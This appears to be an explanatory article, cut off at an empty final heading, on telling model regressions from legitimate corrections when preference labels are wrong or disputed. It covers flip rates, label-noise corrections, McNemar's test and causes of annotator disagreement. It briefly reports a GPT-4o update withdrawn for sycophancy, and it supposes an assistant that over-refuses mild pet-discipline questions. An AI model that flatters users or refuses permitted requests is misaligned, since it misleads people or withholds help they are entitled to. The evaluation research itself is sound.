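# Telling a Model Regression from a Legitimate Correction When Preference Labels Are Disputed

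## Model updates, preference labels and the meaning of a flip

A preference label is a stored judgment that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models on large collections of these labels, and researchers reuse many of them as test items. When a developer updates a model, it can run the old and new versions through the same tests. Both versions get the same verdict on most items. An item whose verdict changes is called a flip. A negative flip goes from right to wrong, and a positive flip goes from wrong to right.

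"Right" here means only that the model agreed with the reference label, the label that the testers count as correct. A negative flip can therefore be a regression, in which the new version moved to a worse answer, or a legitimate correction, in which it moved to a better answer that is scored as wrong because the reference label is mistaken or outdated. The scores are the same in both cases. Someone can check the label on an arithmetic problem by redoing the sum, but careful people may prefer different responses to a request for advice.

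Developers face this problem often. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o during the model's first year in ChatGPT (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025), and later announced that newer models would replace GPT-5.5 Instant (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). A higher average score can hide many changes on individual questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions to two successive versions of Meta's Llama 3 model, ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the newer version did better on 11.0% of the questions and worse on 10.3%, counting only changes too large to attribute to random variation between samples.

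### From a human choice to a training signal

Developers usually collect a preference label by showing a person a prompt with two responses and asking which is better. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Developers typically reduce the rating to a binary signal before training, which no longer distinguishes a slight preference from a strong one. They call the favoured response "chosen" and the other "rejected". As Lambert points out, "chosen" means better than the alternative shown, so both responses may be wrong.

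A stored label often combines several people's judgments according to a set of rules. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built at NVIDIA in which three to five people judged each pair of responses independently. Each picked one of six grades of preference, or declared neither response valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team then dropped every pair that any annotator had called invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three grades closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three were more than two steps apart, and otherwise rounded their average to get the label. Different rules would have produced somewhat different labels from the same judgments.

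A reward model learns from such pairs to give any response a numerical score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard formula, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the predicted probability that A is the better one is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If A scores 2 and the other response scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices recorded in the data as probable as possible. If an annotator chose the wrong response, training pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

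The reward model can then help train the assistant. In OpenAI's description, the language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. Preference labels are one of several sources of these signals, and they need not come from people. Lambert reports that many teams use judgments by other AI models because human data is so expensive.

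### Old labels as test items

A preference label can be used as a test item with no extra work. The tester hides the label, has a reward model score both responses, and counts the item as correct if the chosen response gets the higher score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes this rule and a test set of 16,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. Some datasets are already split into training and test sets, such as HH-RLHF, an early collection of conversations from Anthropic with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing.

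In this setting, the two responses stay fixed, so the stored label still refers to the same texts the annotators read. Only the scorer changes between versions. The scorer is either a reward model or an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to decide which response is better.

Testing an updated assistant is different because it writes new text that no annotator has seen, so the old label does not strictly apply. The new text needs a fresh comparison, often by an LLM judge, with either the old version's output or a fixed baseline. The benchmark Arena-Hard uses a fixed baseline. For each of its 500 prompts, a judge compares the candidate's answer with a stored answer from an early GPT-4. A flip in this setting can come from the assistant, from the judge, or from a tester who applied an old label to the new text.

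### One prompt, five explanations

The MultiPref dataset contains about 10,000 pairs with four judgments each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Its official labels follow the majority, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). One of its prompts asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response refuses, saying that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, while the other starts to list acceptable ways. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the pair as an example of annotators disagreeing over a safety refusal.

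Suppose the reference label favours the list, and an update produces a negative flip. With fixed responses, the old reward model scored the list higher and the new one scores the refusal higher. With fresh outputs, the old assistant wrote a list and the new one refuses. At least five things could have happened.

The model may have got worse. Perhaps the list held only mild measures, such as holding a dog back by its collar, and the new version now refuses almost anything that mentions discipline, so owners lose a useful answer. Regressions are easier to recognise when a question has a correct answer. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) includes an example in which a teacher gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each to 15 students who pay $15. The old model correctly calculated the week's income as $7,425.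 The new one gave $2,925, the result of counting the weekday classes once instead of five times. Changes outside the model can also make its output worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced users' complaints about Claude's responses to three changes in the products around the model.

The original label may also have been an annotation error, meaning that it had no valid reason behind it, for example because the annotator skimmed the responses or clicked on the wrong side. If the list recommended hitting the animal and the annotator missed that, the new refusal is a legitimate correction. Test sets do contain such errors. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched HH-RLHF for mislabelled pairs and had a language model arbitrate the suspects. On test pairs that the arbitrator confirmed as errors,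 preference-trained models disagreed with the stored label 73% to 83% of the time, and were scored as wrong on the benchmark each time. These figures depend on the arbitrator being right. The disagreement rose to between 87% and 95% on pairs where three arbitrators from different model families agreed.

A label can also be correct when it is made and become outdated later. The annotators may have been told to favour direct answers before the company decided that its assistant should steer owners away from physical punishment. The refusal would then be the better response now, even though the list was better under the original instructions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists labels that change over time as a separate problem from the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness.

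Judges may also really disagree. One annotator thinks that any list of physical punishments invites cruelty, while another thinks that an owner who asks what is acceptable deserves to be told. Both have read the responses carefully. If competent judges remain split after review, the flip is a contested flip, neither a clear regression nor a clear correction. Such disagreement is common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also acknowledges that no single default can suit everyone who uses ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time.

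Automatic scorers mostly don't show when annotators disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an LLM judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators, against 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. Standard reward models also favoured one side about as strongly in both groups. Where annotators were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. On the pet prompt, an assistant that moves from the list to the refusal would therefore probably lose the comparison, whether or not the refusal is the better response.

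Finally, the model's behavior may not have changed at all. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness. If both versions write the list 60% of the time and refuse 40% of the time, a test with one sample from each will show the list followed by a refusal in 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, of runs. Cacioli's single-run comparison of the two Llama versions flagged 329 questions as changed, but repeated sampling showed no reliable change on 83 of them, about a quarter. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

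LLM judges vary too, even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped from run to run, depending on the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two other judges at the same setting. For Ayyagari's main judge, the noise largely averaged out of the overall ranking of models, but that does not help someone who has to decide about one item.

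### Measuring how far judges agree

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to be fooled by, since two people who choose between two options by tossing coins will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label,

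kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give a case in which the two measures come far apart. Two automatic classifiers sorted 7,795 user questions into controversial and not controversial:

| | Classifier 2: not controversial | Classifier 2: controversial | Total |
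|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1: not controversial | 6,720 | 988 | 7,708 |
| Classifier 1: controversial | 23 | 64 | 87 |
| Total | 6,743 | 1,052 | 7,795 |

The classifiers agree on 6,720 + 64 = 6,784 questions, so p_o is 0.870. p_e is the chance that both label a question "not controversial", (7,708/7,795) × (6,743/7,795) = 0.855, plus the chance that both label it "controversial", (87/7,795) × (1,052/7,795) = 0.002, which gives 0.857. Kappa is then (0.870 − 0.857) / (1 − 0.857), or about 0.09. Nearly all of the 87% agreement comes from questions that neither classifier flagged. Both flagged 64 of the 1,075 questions that at least one flagged.

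Preference pairs are usually more balanced, because the better response is about as likely to appear on the left as on the right. Two annotators who each favour the left half the time and agree on 80% of pairs have a kappa of 0.60. When the labels have grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats "much better" against "much worse" as a bigger disagreement than one between neighbouring grades. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they calculated it after removing outlying marks and the most disputed pairs, so it gives little indication of how much people disagreed at the start.

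Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, and it works for any number of annotators, even when each has seen only some of the items. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Kraus and Kroll took 50 of the questions on which their classifiers had disagreed, showed ten to each of 80 people, and asked whether a reply would have to be subjective or value-based. Alpha was 0.21, which indicates low agreement.

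These numbers don't show why annotators disagree. Careless annotators can produce the same kappa as thoughtful annotators with different values, and a kappa for a whole dataset doesn't show what happened on the pet prompt.

### What depends on the verdict

A developer who reads a flip as a regression may hold back a release. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o that had done well in offline evaluations and user tests, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it cannot measure them perfectly. This makes it more important to read a flip correctly, since a false alarm can now block a better model and a regression mistaken for a correction still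 reaches the public.

The verdict also affects training. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which defined negative flips for image classifiers, proposed reducing them by training the new model to stay close to the old model's outputs, especially on training examples where the old model's answer matched the label. On ImageNet, this cut negative flips from 6.44% of test items to 2.35%, while the error rate barely changed. The method works as intended if the labels are sound. If the same idea were applied to the pet prompt with a label that mistakenly favoured the list, training would pull the new assistant back towards the old, worse answer.

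## How flips are counted, and what a wrong label does to the count

Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate (NFR) so that developers could measure what an update breaks as well as what it improves. A test with N items gives this rate and its counterpart, the positive flip rate (PFR):

NFR = negative flips / N

PFR = positive flips / N

Each positive flip adds a right answer and each negative flip removes one, so the two rates determine the change in accuracy:

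accuracy change = PFR − NFR

Flips in opposite directions can cancel out completely. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both got 78.3% of the test images right, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those flips split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would give an NFR of 5.2% and no change in accuracy.

Reward models behave similarly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10% of pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the models' preferences flipped on 11% of pairs. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counts the flips in a model that answers questions about images. After training to decline unanswerable questions, the model lost 62 correct answers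 and repaired 41 wrong ones on 5,626 answerable questions, which lowered its accuracy by 0.37 percentage points.

NFR can never exceed the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare a model that errs on 30% of items with one that errs on 5%. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, therefore divide one by the other:

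negative flip impact = NFR / (new model's error rate)

Dividing the negative flip rate (NFR) by the new model's error rate gives the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. In one test, a system that turns spoken requests into structured commands moved to a larger language model. Its accuracy rose from 85.67% to 86.97%, with an NFR of 3.32%. The new error rate was 13.03%, so about a quarter of the larger model's errors were new.

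### When the label is wrong

These formulas treat the reference label as the truth. Suppose instead that every pair has a better response, but that a share e of the stored labels names the other one. (Contested pairs, which have no agreed better response, need different treatment.)

A preference pair has only two possible answers, so a wrong label reverses every verdict on it. If both versions picked the better response, the test scores both as wrong, and there is still no flip. If the new version switched from the worse response to the better one, the test records this gain as a negative flip, from right to wrong. It likewise records a true loss as a positive flip, and the total number of flips stays the same.

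Let n be the true loss rate and p the true gain rate, and assume that labels are wrong equally often on gains and on losses. Then

observed NFR = (1 − e)n + ep

observed PFR = (1 − e)p + en

and subtracting the first from the second gives

observed net gain = (1 − 2e)(p − n).

Take 1,000 pairs on which an update produces 80 true gains and 20 true losses, and let 15% of the labels be wrong. On average, the flips divide as follows:

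| | Label correct | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gains | 68 positive flips | 12 negative flips | 80 |
| True losses | 17 negative flips | 3 positive flips | 20 |

The tester sees 29 negative flips and 71 positive ones, for an apparent net gain of 4.2 points. The true gain is 6.0 points, and 12 of the 29 negative flips (41%) are legitimate corrections. Three of the positive flips are real regressions, which a team that rechecks only failures will miss.

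Corrections make up a larger share of the negative flips as the update gets better, because wrong labels reverse more true gains. With 20 true losses and 15% of labels wrong, corrections outnumber regressions once there are more than 113 true gains. A new version that never gets worse still has an observed NFR of ep. With 80 gains, no losses and the same error rate, there are 12 negative flips, all corrections, and a release rule that allowed no negative flips would block the update.

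The same wrong labels that raise the apparent NFR can lower the apparent negative flip impact. If the new version in the example truly errs on 100 of the 1,000 pairs, its 20 true losses give an impact of 20%. Wrong labels raise the apparent errors to 220, made up of 135 of the 900 good choices and 85 of the 100 bad ones. The apparent impact is then 29/220, or 13%.

### Correcting the count

A tester who knows e can reverse the calculation. Dividing the observed net gain of 4.2 points by 1 − 2e, which is 0.7, recovers the true gain of 6.0. The loss rate follows from

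n = ((1 − e) × observed NFR − e × observed PFR) / (1 − 2e),

which gives (0.85 × 29 − 0.15 × 71) / 0.7 = 20 losses per 1,000 pairs. Epidemiologists have long used a correction of this kind, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to the scores that LLM judges give.

The estimated number of true losses depends heavily on e. For the same 29 negative and 71 positive flips, it is about 24 if 10% of labels are wrong, 15 if 20% are wrong, and zero if 29% are wrong. Testers rarely know the error rate that precisely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five datasets. The flagged share ranged from 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF to 47.8% in SHP, and was 39.0% in HH-RLHF.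 The HH-RLHF figure is hard to use as e because it is a share of 321,600 single responses, twice the number of training pairs. A poor response can be correctly labelled as chosen and still look suspicious on its own.

Even a perfect estimate of e would only tell the tester how many corrections to expect. Finding them still requires looking at the items.

### When label errors and flips are related

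The derivation assumed that labels are wrong equally often on gains and losses. Lam and Stork (2003) made a similar assumption in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, when they worked out how much one can learn about a classifier from a test with known label errors. They required the classifier and the person labelling the data to be statistically independent. For cases where the two are not independent, they derived only upper and lower bounds on the classifier's error.

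Those bounds can be wide. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (2009), Cormack and Kołcz consider a spam filter that errs on 0.5% of messages, tested against labels that are wrong on 6%. The filter's apparent error rate can be from 5.5% to 6.5%, depending on how many of its errors fall on mislabelled messages. A filter with a true error rate of 1% can appear to err on 5% to 7%, so the worse filter can get the better result.

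Model updates offer an obvious way for this to happen. Suppose the old reward model learned from the same annotators who labelled the test, and picked up some of their mistakes. Where the new version truly improves on it, the old version was wrong, and the label is then more likely than usual to be wrong in the same way. If labels are wrong on 40% of the true gains but only 5% of the true losses, the 1,000-pair example changes to

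negative flips = 0.95 × 20 + 0.40 × 80 = 51

positive flips = 0.60 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 49.

A true gain of 6 points now looks like a loss of 0.2. Wrong labels can also inflate the gain, when the new version is the one that learned the annotators' mistakes. With the two error rates swapped, the tester sees 16 negative and 84 positive flips, and the gain looks like 6.8 points.

When each version generates fresh outputs, an LLM judge may also grade them separately and make a mistake about one version but not the other, which creates false flips. If the judge errs independently on 5% of answers, 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the items whose quality stayed the same will appear to flip.

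The judge may also grade one model's answers less accurately than the other's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Mistral was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points. Fiedler compared two different models, not two versions of one, but an update that changes how a model writes could plausibly cause the same problem.

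### Hard items and extra answer options

Flips and label errors both tend to occur on hard items. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a Llama model ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness in its answers. The verdict never changed on 5,604 of them. When the team set most of these stable questions aside, the rest still contained 86% and 89% of the flips between the original model and two compressed versions. Pan and colleagues point out that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

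The average error rate for the whole test therefore tends to understate the error rate among the flips. If 15% of all labels are wrong but 30% of the labels on flipping pairs are wrong, the example has 38 negative and 62 positive flips. The apparent gain falls to 2.4 points, and 24 of the 38 negative flips, nearly two thirds, are corrections.

The old model may also be more likely to learn wrong labels on hard pairs. When Wu swapped 30% of the training labels, the smaller of his two reward models changed its preference on 23% of pairs if the swaps were on the pairs with the largest score differences, and on 40% if they were on the pairs with the smallest.

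Factual tests often have more than two answer options, and this weakens the effect of a wrong label. Take a question with four options on which the new version moves from a wrong answer to the right one. A wrong label turns this into a negative flip only if it happens to name the option that the old version chose. Otherwise the test scores both versions as wrong and the gain disappears from the count. If there are c options and the label errors spread evenly over the wrong ones,

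observed net gain = (1 − ec/(c − 1))(p − n).

With two options this is the earlier formula. With four options and e at 15%, the true 6-point gain shows up as 4.8 points, and only 4 of the 80 true gains become negative flips. (Items on which the versions chose different wrong answers can also flip if the label names one of them, but these add equally to both sides on average.)

Real label errors are seldom spread evenly. People and models often choose the same plausible wrong answer, and if the mistaken label always names the option that the old version chose, all 12 corrections are again counted as negative flips. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares the two kinds of error in the training data of a classifier that sorts customer questions by topic. With 20% of labels wrong, accuracy fell by 3.4 points when the errors were random and by 7.4 points when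 each wrong label named the most easily confused topic, such as "password" for a question about logging in.

Uneven errors can also change which model wins. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that a test set with wrong labels is guaranteed to pick the same best model as a clean one only if the errors are uniform and symmetric. In one of its examples, 42% of labels were wrong, with errors between particular pairs of classes. The model that did best on those labels was 18% less accurate on clean data than the best available model.

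### Ruling out chance

It is worth checking that a flip would happen again before asking whether it is a regression or a correction. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with the same command, at temperature zero, and 1.31% of verdicts changed. Different hardware or serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, which is sometimes enough to change a word. At 2.8%, about 14 of every 1,000 items would go from right to wrong with no update to the model.

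Other systems vary more. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 5.37% of verdicts changed between two runs of a set of current models, with no changes for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports an LLM judge that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. Running the old version twice under the same conditions is therefore a sensible first step, because it shows how many flips appear without an update.

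A reward model that scores fixed texts varies much less from run to run, but retraining it can change its preferences. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) retrained a language model, changing only the random seed, and found negative flip rates (NFRs) of 2.3% to 4.2% on four tasks. Those flips affect anyone who uses the retrained model, since it will keep giving the new answers. But they are poor evidence that a new method or dataset made the model worse, because another seed would have produced different flips.

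When outputs are random, sampling each version many times helps show whether a single item has really changed. If the old version is right in 9 of 10 runs and the new one in 2 of 10, the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005 by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts). A change from 7 of 10 to 4 of 10 could easily be chance (p = 0.37). Someone who checks 1,000 items needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5%, which could wrongly flag as many as 50 unchanged items.

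Repeated sampling also makes the overall comparison more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to variation in a model's answers from noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging over many answers reduces only the first kind. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores typically need to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the tester treats the scores as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

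### McNemar's test

The standard way to compare two versions item by item is McNemar's test, published in 1947. It ignores items on which the versions agree. If the update made no overall difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

With few flips, a tester can calculate the p-value directly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, on which a new method fixes 8 and breaks 1. Nine coin tosses have 512 possible sequences, and 20 of them split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, so the p-value is 20/512, or 0.039.

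With more flips there is a convenient approximation. If b is the number of negative flips and c the number of positive flips, the tester calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and compares it with 3.84, the value that chance alone would exceed about 5% of the time. The 1,000-pair example gives (29 − 71)² / 100 = 17.6, with a p-value of about 0.00003. The new version's higher score is very unlikely to be luck.

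The direction of the flips matters more than their number. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of the same Llama model that flipped on similar shares of items, 8.7% and 9.0%. In the first, the flips almost exactly cancelled out. The second lost 0.79 points of accuracy (one-sided McNemar's test, p = 0.00002). A limit on the total flip rate would have treated the two alike.

Wrong labels make the test weaker. With perfect labels, the example would have 20 negative and 80 positive flips, and the statistic would be 36 instead of 17.6. Label errors shrink the difference between the two counts by a factor of 1 − 2e but don't change their sum, so the statistic shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2e)², or 0.49 when e is 15%. The tester then needs about twice as many pairs to get equally strong evidence.

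Small improvements take many pairs to detect, especially when some labels are wrong. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for the number of items needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level. By this formula, detecting a true one-point gain from an update that flips 10% of pairs takes about 7,800 pairs if all labels are correct and 16,000 if 15% are wrong. Many public comparisons are too small even if their labels are perfect. Kotawala found that 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on one leaderboard had too few items for the differences they displayed.

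More data cannot fix label errors that favour one version. In the earlier example of an old model that had learned the annotators' mistakes, a true gain of 6 points produced 51 negative and 49 positive flips on 1,000 pairs, a difference that is not statistically significant under McNemar's test. On 100,000 pairs, the same rates produce 5,100 negative and 4,900 positive flips, the test statistic rises to 4.0, and the improved model appears to have regressed by a statistically significant amount.

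## Why annotators disagree, and when a label is an error

The corrections in the last section depend on knowing what share of labels is wrong, and a count of disagreements doesn't give that share. Two people can label the same pair differently because one misread it, which is an annotation error, or because they want different things from an answer, which is human label variation. The stored labels look the same in both cases.

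### Ten causes of disagreement

Most published preference datasets give one label per pair, so nobody can study disagreement in them. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares experts' labels with crowdworkers', encountered this problem in two datasets. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, no two people had rated the same item, and HelpSteer2 came with combined scores and no annotator identities. Zhang and colleagues worked with the creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to release the individual judgments.

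MultiPref's 189 annotators compared the two responses directly and said whether the one they preferred was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between the scores. They called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different responses, but left out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or tied. The shares given earlier, 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2, therefore exclude the mildest disagreements, while the low kappas (0.268 and 0.389) cover all pairs.

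To find out why people disagreed, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. One pair can have several, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Cause | What divided the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | What the user was asking for | 20% | 22% |
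| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the responses | Whether a mistake is there, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusing because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
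| Refuse vs. refuse | How to word a refusal | 20% | 0% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and both amounted to "it depends". A HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other agreed to pretend and displayed a command prompt. A careful person could choose either response in both cases. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity and how annotators read vague prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements, and concluded that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

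This is good evidence that the pairs gave people something to disagree about, but weaker evidence of why any particular person chose as they did. The team inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, so an accidental click on the wrong necklace answer would still look like a disagreement over length. When three team members sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the causes was moderate (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

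The row for errors refers to mistakes in the responses, not in the labels. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain group in number theory. One response suggested Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other suggested the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither solves the problem, but an annotator who doesn't know that can judge the responses on little except style.

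Carelessness is probably not the main explanation either. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to record how people read before choosing. Annotators went back to a response in about half of the trials, and re-reading was associated with higher agreement, so care may help. But long reading times were associated with lower agreement, probably because some pairs are hard to decide. If most disagreement came from skimming, we would expect agreement to be higher when people read for longer.

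### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Asking the same person twice shows whether a choice reflects a settled preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of how people want assistants to use what they remember about a user. Participants preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 repeated comparisons. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called the preferred response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The team then used only the "much better" pairs for testing.

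A simple model shows what this could mean for a dataset. Suppose each annotator has a usual choice on every pair and makes it with probability q. The chance of choosing the same way twice is

q² + (1 − q)²,

which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. A single stored label would then go against its own author's usual view one time in five. A majority of three people with the same usual view would still go against it about 10% of the time. Four such people would fail to agree unanimously on 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴ = 59% of pairs, although they all want the same thing.

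The real figures are probably lower for many datasets. The study was small, counted a move to "about the same" as a change, and asked about an unusual and personal kind of response. Still, the calculation shows that a split vote does not prove that people have different tastes. Some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues attribute to taste could be indecision between two acceptable answers.

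Other evidence on consistency is mixed. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. People were much more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which asked them to rate how similar two responses were. When they saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. Judging how similar two texts are may be easier than judging which is better.

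Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels don't express a preference. They compared ratings that the same person gave to the same or very similar material on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 comparisons (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the ratings differed by that much in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%).

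In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had rated the same exchange more than once. The team judged that 25 of these were "non-attitudes", answers from someone with no real opinion. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team classified another 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The team attributed four of the remaining five cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

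These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the team selected them for being inconsistent and then inferred the reason for the inconsistency from the content. An annotator's scores can also change while their preference stays the same. Someone in a generous mood may score both responses in a pair 20 points higher and still prefer the same one.

In PluriHarms, small changes in wording sometimes changed ratings substantially. On pairs of prompts that the team considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a differently worded version 0.

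Dropping the least consistent annotators could remove one side of a real disagreement. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped such annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent annotators had given harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The team takes this as a sign that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. But the high ratings may also explain the consistency, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 leaves little room for their ratings to vary.

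Consistency checks also miss annotators who apply the wrong standard every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can label consistently even though they are answering different questions.

### Tired or distressed annotators

An annotator's judgment may also depend on working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that annotators under sustained stress, for example from reading distressing material for hours, start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation.

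If this happens, averaging over more people won't remove it. Let p₀ be the probability that an annotator chooses the comforting response under normal conditions, f the share of labels given under stress, and δ the change that stress produces. The overall probability is then

p = p₀ + fδ.

If stress affects 20% of labels and makes the comforting response 15 percentage points more likely to win on those labels, that response's overall win rate rises by 3 points, however many labels the company buys. If annotators work in groups under shared conditions, their judgments may be correlated. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 annotators provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

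Nobody has yet shown that this happens to preference annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it as a hypothesis, based on evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material. If they are right, annotators' preference for validating responses should grow as they see more distressing content. Only the companies have the records needed to test this. The hypothesis would lose support if an analysis that controlled for topic found no drift in labels during a session.

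Labels of this kind would be hard to classify. A person who chose the gentler answer at the end of a bad shift may have read both responses correctly and preferred that answer at the time, but might not choose it the next morning.

### Safety labels and unclear instructions

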